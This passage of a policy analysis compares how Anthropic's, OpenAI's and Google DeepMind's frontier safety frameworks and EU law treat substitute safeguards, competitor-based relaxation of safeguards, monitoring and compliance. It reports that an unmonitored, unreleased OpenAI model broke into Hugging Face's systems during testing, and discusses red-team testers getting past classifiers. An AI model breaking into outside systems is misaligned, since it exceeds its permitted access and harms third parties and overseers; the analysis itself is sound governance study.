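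Anthropic moved away from lists of controls in stages. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the company's first policy, in 2023, specified the mitigations needed at each level and promised to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement them in time. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced many of the detailed safeguards with overall standards and criteria for meeting them. Those criteria could still be fairly specific. Under version 2.2, for instance, Anthropic expected meeting the ASL-3 security standard to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

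Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further in February 2026, and the latest edition, version 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July. For each capability threshold, it sets out Anthropic's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. These recommendations call for an argument rather than a list of required measures. Once a model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The policy adds that this will "likely require" measures such as restrictions on the model that users cannot reliably get around.

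Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but does not guarantee it, partly because attackers keep adapting. More generally, it declines to promise that it will follow the industry recommendations whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic says it dropped the lists because, for future levels of capability, a specific list of controls proved "overly rigid". The policy's change log gives better examples of rigid testing rules than of rigid safeguards. One old rule required a full assessment every three months, and Anthropic found that its teams were running frequent tests at the expense of better ones. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, because new research can make such methods outdated. A list of safeguards could easily become outdated too, but the log gives no example of a listed safeguard that had become useless or harmful.

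Anthropic acknowledges a disadvantage of the new approach: developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation. The methods for settling such disagreements are also new. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes even the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

Anthropic sets a more definite standard for changing the protections it already has. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content) that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It may change the specifics as long as it maintains "equally or more robust measures" and publishes updates.

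This allows equivalent substitutes without prior outside approval, but gives outsiders something to check. Suppose expert testers needed 40 hours on average to get past the first classifiers and 55 hours to get past their replacements. That would be good evidence that the replacements were more robust, at least against those testers, but it would not show that the public was as safe as before, because the model behind the new classifiers might be more dangerous.

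The policy's next threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" its ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses. But it recommends that developers across the industry meet a higher standard at this threshold, one that would probably stop even well-funded and well-staffed groups. Substitute safeguards could therefore match Anthropic's existing ones and still fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

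### Deviations that Anthropic reports afterwards

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the safeguards in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. Anthropic must then either keep its practices in line with that description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It must also discuss how they affected overall risk.

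Under the policy, Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that an ongoing deviation does not significantly increase risk. The policy sets no such limit for a temporary deviation, and does not define "temporary". If a developer with this policy had described two-person devices on all its machines, it could run the cluster without them until May and explain this later. It would not have to show that the cages and bag searches were as good as the devices.

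This is hard to reconcile with the promise of equally or more robust measures. According to a footnote, the column containing that promise only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. The nearest commitment in the policy itself is the weaker one about deviations. Anthropic may therefore not have ruled out every temporary reduction in its safeguards.

Reporting can also be slow. A Risk Report may describe the position 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so a deviation that began just after one report's cut-off date could go unpublished for about seven months. Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy and may redact sensitive details, but it must disclose that it has done so. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not assess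 whether the results were safe.

Nuclear plants can also ask for relief after an inspection, but the NRC has to decide whether to grant it, whereas Anthropic only has to report. But if the reports are candid and complete, anyone could use them to compile a central record of the kind the NRC lacked when GAO examined the agency's fire rules.

### OpenAI's test of sufficiency

OpenAI has less need for a clause on substitutes because it chooses safeguards separately for each launch. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

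OpenAI's staff first identify the plausible ways a release could lead to such harm. They then choose safeguards against each, decide how to measure whether those safeguards work, and set a threshold for success. An appendix gives many examples, but these "should not be construed as a definitive checklist".

To show that misuse is under control, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For instance, it could let a model answer detailed questions about viruses if it carefully checked who was asking. This can comply with OpenAI's framework without an exception, whereas a framework that required the model to refuse such questions would need one. If the proposed safeguards are not good enough, an internal advisory group can recommend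 stronger ones or different release conditions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how small the remaining risk must be. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the document better organised than its predecessor but objects that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and so commit OpenAI to little. The objection is fair, because a rocket company can choose how to protect the public only within a numerical limit on risk set by the FAA, and OpenAI's framework has no such limit.

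OpenAI's success thresholds for individual safeguards could partly make up for this. If OpenAI required monitoring to catch a certain share of attacks, for example, it could require the same of any replacement. But OpenAI promises in the framework only to publish information about the safeguards, which it may summarise or redact, so outsiders may never see the thresholds.

The part on security is more prescriptive. It lists practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models, including multi-factor authentication for employees and regular checks of the security controls by outside auditors. Other items on the list, such as a layered security strategy, are broad enough to be met in many ways.

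OpenAI's framework has no clause that lets it replace a listed security practice with an equivalent one. The better reading is that the outside audit on the list is compulsory, because the main part of the framework requires security controls that meet the High standard and refers to the list. But the list is in an appendix that begins by describing its contents as illustrative, so OpenAI could still defend replacing the outside audit with an internal one.

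### A halt with no substitute

The rules for Critical models are much firmer. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It cannot continue training under interim measures, such as a slow connection and a guard, while it develops better protections.

OpenAI can lift the rule's restriction by writing the missing standard, but the framework does not specify how demanding that standard must be. Read alone, the rule would also let OpenAI resume work after specifying the safeguards but before building them. Another section prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but the decision then depends on the same undefined test.

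OpenAI has since decided that the framework needs changing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader approach that would extend beyond it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI wanted to require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI treats that as a long-term aspiration. OpenAI is therefore also moving towards safety arguments, but it would have to produce them at a fixed point.

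### Google's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind's approach falls between a list and an open test. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection, and recommends levels of security for the weights of models that reach them. But Google can accept a lower level if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The recommendation works rather like an FAA advisory circular, except that Google itself decides whether an alternative is good enough.

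Google gives two examples of how it might justify such a decision. The first is that the model's security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. This resembles Boeing's argument that the 737 MAX 7 would be as safe as two aircraft with the same fault. If the other AI models have weak security, matching it does not show that the weights are as safe as they would be at the recommended level. The comparison also leaves open whether a developer can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor's.

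The second example is that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. No security measure can prevent the theft of weights that anyone can download, so Google would be making an exemption from the recommended level, not offering an equivalent substitute. To publicly release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, Google must still judge that its deployment safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

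Google has no fixed list of deployment safeguards. It may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always predict what will suit future models. It does have a set process, in which staff apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk and have the result reviewed. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, a safety case informs the assessment. Google admits that these judgements are partly subjective, and it aims for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

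Google can skip the usual capability assessment for some low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. The responsible internal body must find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For a Critical Capability Level, that finding requires a safety case. In effect, Google can assume a model has reached the threshold instead of testing whether it has. This is sensible if restricting access would contain a dangerous model, but it depends heavily on choosing the right testers.

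### Rewriting and rereading the rules

All three companies can amend their frameworks. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text and a record of what changed no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to object beforehand. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and Google expects its own to change substantially.

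Anthropic also has a safety roadmap, a set of public goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. It promises to try not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Few rules address this kind of weakening so directly. It would be a good principle for the main policy too, since amending a requirement because it is hard to meet amounts to granting an exemption.

Interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment. Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about what it means. In July 2026, the company published one such judgement about its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles grew at the same rate, so that overall progress stayed constant. It revised the text to make that clear, arguing that the threshold is meant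 to detect AI progress that keeps accelerating. Because Anthropic published this interpretation, people outside the company know about it and can disagree with it.

OpenAI uses a document separate from its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. According to this document, the two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. The same safeguard could then satisfy one framework and depart from the other.

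| Clause | Kind of departure | Test | Time limit and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, interim measures | Interim measure and equivalent substitute | Same level of assurance | Until the standard is in place; plan goes to the board and the trust |
| Anthropic 2.2, trusted users | Equivalent substitute | Equivalent levels of assurance | No fixed end; safeguards need new approval at least once a year |
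| Anthropic 3.4, changes to ASL-3 measures | Equivalent substitute | Equally or more robust | No end date; updates in Risk Reports |
| Anthropic 3.4, other deviations | Interim measure or exemption | Strong attempt to avoid significantly more risk, for ongoing changes only | No end date; generally in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI 2, High models | Usually none, because OpenAI chooses the measures | Risk sufficiently minimised | Information at major launches, possibly redacted |
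| OpenAI 2, Critical models | None; OpenAI must write the missing standard | Undefined Critical standard | Halt until OpenAI specifies the standard |
| Google 3.1, security of weights | Substitute or exemption | Adequate security, or benefits of open release outweigh risks | No end date in the clause |

### What a developer loses without a list

Writing a framework in terms of results can make it easier to adopt new safeguards. If a chip maker started selling processors that never release a model's weights, even to two authorised employees, a developer with an outcome-based rule could install them at once. A developer that had promised two-person devices would have to request an exception, amend its framework or keep buying devices it no longer needed. A list of required measures may also encourage a company to tick off every item while ignoring a danger that nobody listed.

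But a company that has to prevent every plausible harm must first anticipate each one. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. During testing, one of its unreleased models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

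A list from 2025 might have had the same gap. But a simple rule to monitor every test with tools would have been safer, because nobody would have had to guess the model's abilities first. OpenAI has now adopted a similar rule, which requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools once a model is at least as capable as one called Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

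A rule this specific makes a substitute easier to judge. If an engineer proposes a monitor that costs half as much, colleagues can compare how much dangerous activity each monitor catches and how quickly. The FAA could assess Boeing's flap lever similarly because the regulation stated where the lever should be, and its staff could ask what that position was for. An outsider told only that security is adequate has to judge the whole argument, often without the evidence.

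Vague wording also makes it harder to see when developers weaken their safeguards. Zhu could trace how developers had weakened their commitments because the old ones were specific enough to compare with the new ones. If a framework promises only a strong argument, a company can replace a good safeguard with a worse one without revising the framework. A study like Zhu's would then find fewer changes, even if safeguards were getting worse.

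People outside a company also make plans based on its promises. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the move from version 2.2 broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, so those people should have expected amendments. Even so, a promise of particular safeguards is easier to rely on than a promise to argue well for whatever safeguards the company later chooses.

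As Anthropic argues, nobody can write a reliable list of controls for models that do not exist yet, but that is a weaker reason to avoid a list for models already in use. A published standard also need not be rigid. The interim clause in Version 2.2 let the company use an alternative that gave the same assurance. The payment card industry similarly keeps its written requirements but lets companies meet many of them in their own way.

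Version 3.4 still provides a partial baseline, since every Risk Report has to describe the safeguards in place. But Anthropic might compare each report only with the previous one and miss a gradual decline. If a filter stopped 5% fewer attacks in each of five successive reports, every decline might look too small to matter, but the last filter would stop about 23% fewer attacks than the original. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones guards against this, because the comparison is always with the first classifiers. Anthropic could make the same promise for its other main safeguards.

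## May a developer lower its safeguards because a competitor has?

In its promise about its classifiers, Anthropic compares new safeguards with its own earlier ones. A developer can also compare itself with its competitors. Suppose the developer whose two-person devices are late learns that another company has released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. A thief who wants help with a weapon no longer needs to steal the developer's model, so the developer might decide not to wait for the devices. It would be claiming that its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other developers' models already pose, is small, not that its cages and bag searches are as good as the devices.

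### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause on this. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for a type of High or Critical capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that last claim.

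Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical models, but the three conditions still apply. The first company to reach a dangerous capability cannot use the clause, because nobody else has created the risk yet.

OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be more protective than the rival. If its filters stopped 95 of every 100 misuse attempts and the rival's stopped 60, OpenAI could go down to 61, and 39 attempts would succeed instead of 5. The condition about overall risk should prevent this unless nearly all the users who newly succeed would have got the same help from the rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether that is true. It also has to know how good the rival's safeguards are. Its staff can test the rival's filters by trying to get past them, but they cannot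 inspect how the rival guards its model weights.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When its internal advisory group decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no formal change to announce. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no competitor clause.

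Google treats comparing its model with other developers' models as an ordinary part of assessing misuse. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. It may also lower the security it recommends for a model's weights if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. In one of Google's examples, the other model's safeguards are less effective than Google's own, but the framework doesn't make this a condition, and it doesn't require Google to announce that it relied on the comparison.

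Google also argues that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers adopt them widely. It says its own adoption would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is plausible for information about weapons, which an attacker could get from whichever model is easiest to fool. It is much less plausible for a model that might itself undermine human control, because another company's dangerous model doesn't make Google's safe. Google seems to recognise this, since it lists other developers' models among the factors to consider for deployment safeguards against misuse but not against misalignment, though neither list is exhaustive.

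### How Anthropic reversed its clause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to GovAI, the second version broadened this exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that, if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

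Anthropic's provision was looser than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards before the rival reached the threshold, and it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival. The provision was in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes, where many readers seem to have missed it. GovAI calls it an escape clause that made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

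Version 3.4 has no such footnote. Instead, in Appendix A, Anthropic describes three situations in which it has additional duties because of its competitors' position. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. The third situation, "general upleveling", can arise with any model. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic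 could introduce at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

GovAI points out that this changes the starting point. Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from more modest ones and promises to go further if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, it therefore has no duty to raise its safeguards, whereas under the old policy it had no grounds for lowering them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

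The appendix also does not require Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. This closely resembles the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic does promise to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever others do, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not oblige it to.

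Marginal risk now mainly affects what Anthropic must disclose. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

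These requirements are useful because a company that relies on its rivals' carelessness has to admit that the total risk is high. But they apply only if Anthropic itself concludes that the risk is high. If it called the industry's risk moderate, it could avoid the extra disclosures, although it would still have to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards.

### Does the argument work?

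The argument for lowering safeguards assumes that another company's model already provides the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards. This is easiest to show when the company has published the model's weights, since anyone can test the model and nobody can recall it. With other models, the weakness may be temporary. A rival might fix its filters in a week, while a developer that had dismantled its own safeguards could need months to rebuild them.

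The next premise is that people who want to cause harm will use the weaker model instead. A determined group probably will, but other people may try only the chatbot they already use and give up when it refuses. Suppose 100 people a year seek help with a weapon, and 80 of them would find the weaker model. A second developer that dropped its safeguards might then help the other 20. If the two models had different gaps in their safeguards, an attacker might also get part of a plan from each.

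The developer then has to assume that a small addition to the existing risk is acceptable. This may be true if only one developer adds to the risk, but not if several do. Suppose that five developers' models together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and that each developer considers it a small increase to raise the total risk by a tenth. One relaxes its filters, and the total rises to 1.1%. The next compares itself with this new total and relaxes its own filters, which raises the total to 1.21%. Once the other three have done the same, the total is 1.61%, an increase of 61%. If all five did this again, it would be about 2.6%.

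The increases also get larger, because each is judged as a proportion of a risk that has already grown. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If all five companies had to measure the total against the original 1%, the first would use up the whole allowance and the others could not lower their safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires no meaningful increase in overall risk, but it does not specify whether OpenAI should measure the increase from the current level or from the level before anyone lowered their safeguards.

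In a more extreme case, two companies offer the same unprotected model, and any attacker refused by one would go to the other. Each company can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would achieve nothing, so both could report a marginal risk of zero, although together they are responsible for all of the risk.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" describes the risks from published weights well, but often does not describe those from a competitor's current safeguards. The competitor could improve its safeguards, and may be leaving them weak because it is making the same argument about Anthropic.

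### Would a lone pause make things worse?

The argument also assumes that safeguards have a downside, since a developer would otherwise have no reason to drop them. Anthropic argues that caution can increase the danger. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that stopping training would not help anyone.

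This is a serious reply, because a careful developer may discover safeguards that others adopt, and it may have more influence on governments while its models are among the best. If it paused development for a year and a careless rival took its customers and researchers, the world could end up with the same dangerous models and fewer people working on their safety. GovAI, whose writers at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, agrees that the collective action problem is real.

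But the reply assumes that the developer is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and every developer has a reason to believe this about itself. It also assumes that the rivals are close behind and would not slow down too. And it justifies continuing research better than it justifies weakening a particular safeguard. A company can keep training models while limiting who may use them, and fitting two-person devices to a cluster is unlikely to make it lose its lead.

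GovAI argues that a pause would also credibly signal that a company thought the risks serious, and might prompt action on the collective problem. A report that called the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not have the same effect. GovAI also worries that other companies will cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

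Thezvi objects that matching one's rivals is a poor standard, because "reality does not grade on a curve". Thezvi predicts that companies will use their competitors as an excuse to go ahead in almost every case, but promises to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

Competitor clauses may also reduce the pressure frameworks were supposed to create, because a company that can blame a competitor has less reason to be embarrassed when it falls short. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3, recalls in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that one original goal was to make companies hurry to get safeguards ready. He thought this could work without ironclad commitments, as long as falling short was embarrassing.

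GovAI thinks a company that kept strict promises with an escape clause would be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not, and so prefers Anthropic's open retreat. The retreat is probably more honest, but that does not make the new commitments strong enough. GovAI itself thinks Anthropic could have made more of them unconditional.

### What a regulator changes

Regulators rarely excuse a company from a rule because a competitor has broken it. An airline could not justify skipping an inspection by showing that another airline had skipped it too. Nor would the other airline's violation give it the distinct situation that an FAA exemption requires. The NRC does consider other plants when it assesses hardship, but it compares a plant's costs with what similar plants spend to comply.

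The difference is partly physical, because a fire hazard in one tower does not make the staircases in the next tower less necessary, whereas a badly protected AI model can make another model's filters less useful. Selling medicines is a closer comparison. If one pharmacy sells a dangerous drug without prescriptions, the checks at the pharmacy across the street prevent less harm. The regulator responds by stopping the first pharmacy, not by letting both sell the drug freely.

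A regulator, unlike a competitor, could order a careless developer to improve its safeguards, so other developers would no longer have to take its risk as given. It could also impose the same costs on every developer at the same time, so a careful developer would lose less by complying. And it could demand security information that rivals would not share with each other.

Anthropic largely accepts this. It thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. GovAI replies that if Anthropic believes this, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

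Even a national regulator could not recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded, though it can ban an unsafe foreign aircraft from its airports. After such a release, some safeguards on similar models might no longer reduce risk enough to justify the burden they impose, and a regulator could reasonably relax them. It would be better placed than any one developer to decide this, because it could add up the risk from all developers and change the rule for everyone at once.

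## What does the law require of an AI developer that takes another route?

The European Union and California now have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to manage severe risks, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. A developer that departs from the usual safeguards still has to fulfil its statutory duties under EU law, while California law mainly requires it to comply with the framework it wrote.

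### Three ways to comply with the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties are largely performance-based. Article 55 does not mention two-person devices or classifiers, so a company has to work out which measures are adequate.

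Under Article 55(2), a company can show compliance in three ways. The safest is to follow a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has requested. A company that does so gains a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat it as meeting every duty the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. In July 2025 no such standard existed for these duties, and the Commission described its code of practice as a temporary tool until one did.

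A developer can also rely on that code. Independent experts led its drafting, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Three weeks later the Commission concluded that the code "adequately covers" the duties, according to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that following the code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, so the code is likely to remain optional.

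A company that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It has the burden of proof, as an applicant to the FAA or the NRC does. But its measures must be adequate for the duties in the Act, not equivalent to the code, so it could in principle do less than the code requires and still comply. Article 55 sets no date for the Commission's assessment and does not require the company to wait for it before releasing a model.

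### What the Commission expects from companies that do not sign

The European Commission (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that it expects companies that do not follow the code to explain how their own measures ensure compliance. They should report these measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. One way to do this is a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. For example, the code calls for a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. A company that hired two security firms instead would list the missing programme as a gap and explain why the firms were likely to find the same flaws.

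A gap analysis makes the code the practical baseline, although the Act does not require safeguards equivalent to the code's. This should help the AI Office, which would otherwise have to assess each company's safeguards from scratch. The voluntary code therefore also largely determines what companies that reject it will have to explain.

Those companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. If a company follows the code, the Commission will focus on checking that it does, and may reduce any fine to reflect the commitments it has kept. The think tank interface expects the extra scrutiny of alternatives to make the code the practical choice for most providers. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), notes that the guidelines do not identify a legal basis for requiring companies outside the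 code to report without being asked. Such a company could therefore decline to volunteer a gap analysis, though the AI Office could then formally request much of the same information.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must use alternative means to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta would have to use alternative means for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU.

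### The first months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

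The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, infers that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that reading is right, the office wants alternatives to cover the same subjects as the code, which is closer to an equivalence test than the Act's wording is.

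*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Most were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies when she spoke to Euractiv, which reported the requests in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

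These steps do not show what the Commission will accept as an adequate alternative. An AI developer has no collection of past decisions comparable to the FAA's database, where aircraft manufacturers can look up earlier equivalence findings. The developer also has to be careful about what it claims, because the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request.

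The Commission normally holds what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to change its safeguards. Cornelißen explains that the company can offer commitments at this stage and the Commission can make them binding. The two sides could agree on a substitute this way, but only after the Commission had found a reason to intervene.

### Alternative security measures in the code

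Companies that sign the code can depart from parts of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets them choose appropriate safeguards against misuse, and those it lists are only examples. Its security appendix is more prescriptive, but it pairs each measure with an objective. For instance, to prevent unauthorised physical access to the systems that hold a model, a company should let only necessary staff into its data centres and regularly inspect the sites for intruders.

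Measure 6.2 lets a company deviate from a listed security measure, perhaps because of how its computer systems are organised, if its alternative achieves the same objective. The company must justify the alternative in its Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. The payment card industry's customized approach is similar, but it requires an assessor to devise tests for each alternative, which the code does not.

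How strict this test is depends on the wording of the objective. One objective is the "prevention" of unauthorised copying of weights to devices the company does not manage, and an alternative that stopped only most of the copying would not achieve it. Another is the "reduction" of the risk from insiders and compromised accounts, so a company could replace a strong measure with a weak one and still claim some reduction. The code partly prevents this by requiring the company to define which attackers its security must protect against, including insiders, and to choose measures that do so.

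The developer whose two-person devices are late may not need to use this clause, because the code does not list such devices. It does list restrictions on physical access and limits on how fast data can leave systems with access to the weights. The locked cages and the slow connection would help provide both. But the code also requires signatories to implement their own frameworks, and this developer promised the devices in its framework. In its next framework assessment, due at least once a year, it would have to record that it had not kept the promise and why. If the problem might continue, it would also need a plan to fix it.

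The developer must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The developer does not have to wait for the office to approve the report. While a model is unreleased, the developer could rely on a weak alternative for months before having to justify it to the office.

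The code encourages alternative methods in one of its recitals, which explain its aims. The signatories agree that a company advances the state of the art if it achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, and that others should consider adopting its method. The code does not specify who decides whether the outcomes are equal, but a company that relies on an innovative method must be able to justify it if the AI Office asks.

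Some of the code's exemptions do not require an equivalent measure. A company that searches early but cannot find qualified outside evaluators may release a model without them, though it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. OSHA also accepts a shortage of qualified people as a reason for a temporary variance, but it requires the employer to work towards compliance.

The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception is narrower than Google's clause on competitors, and it is easier to defend because nobody can recall published weights. But the code does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other is better at everything else.

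### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Developers often release a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. Under the code, the original model can serve as a "safe reference model" if the company completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can also qualify, even without that assessment. In either case, the company must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and it must know the model's design and safeguards in detail, which usually rules out a competitor's model.

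The new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause that kind of harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

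If the model qualifies, the company can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It must justify the comparison in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market during that time, unless the company concludes that the model's risks are unacceptable.

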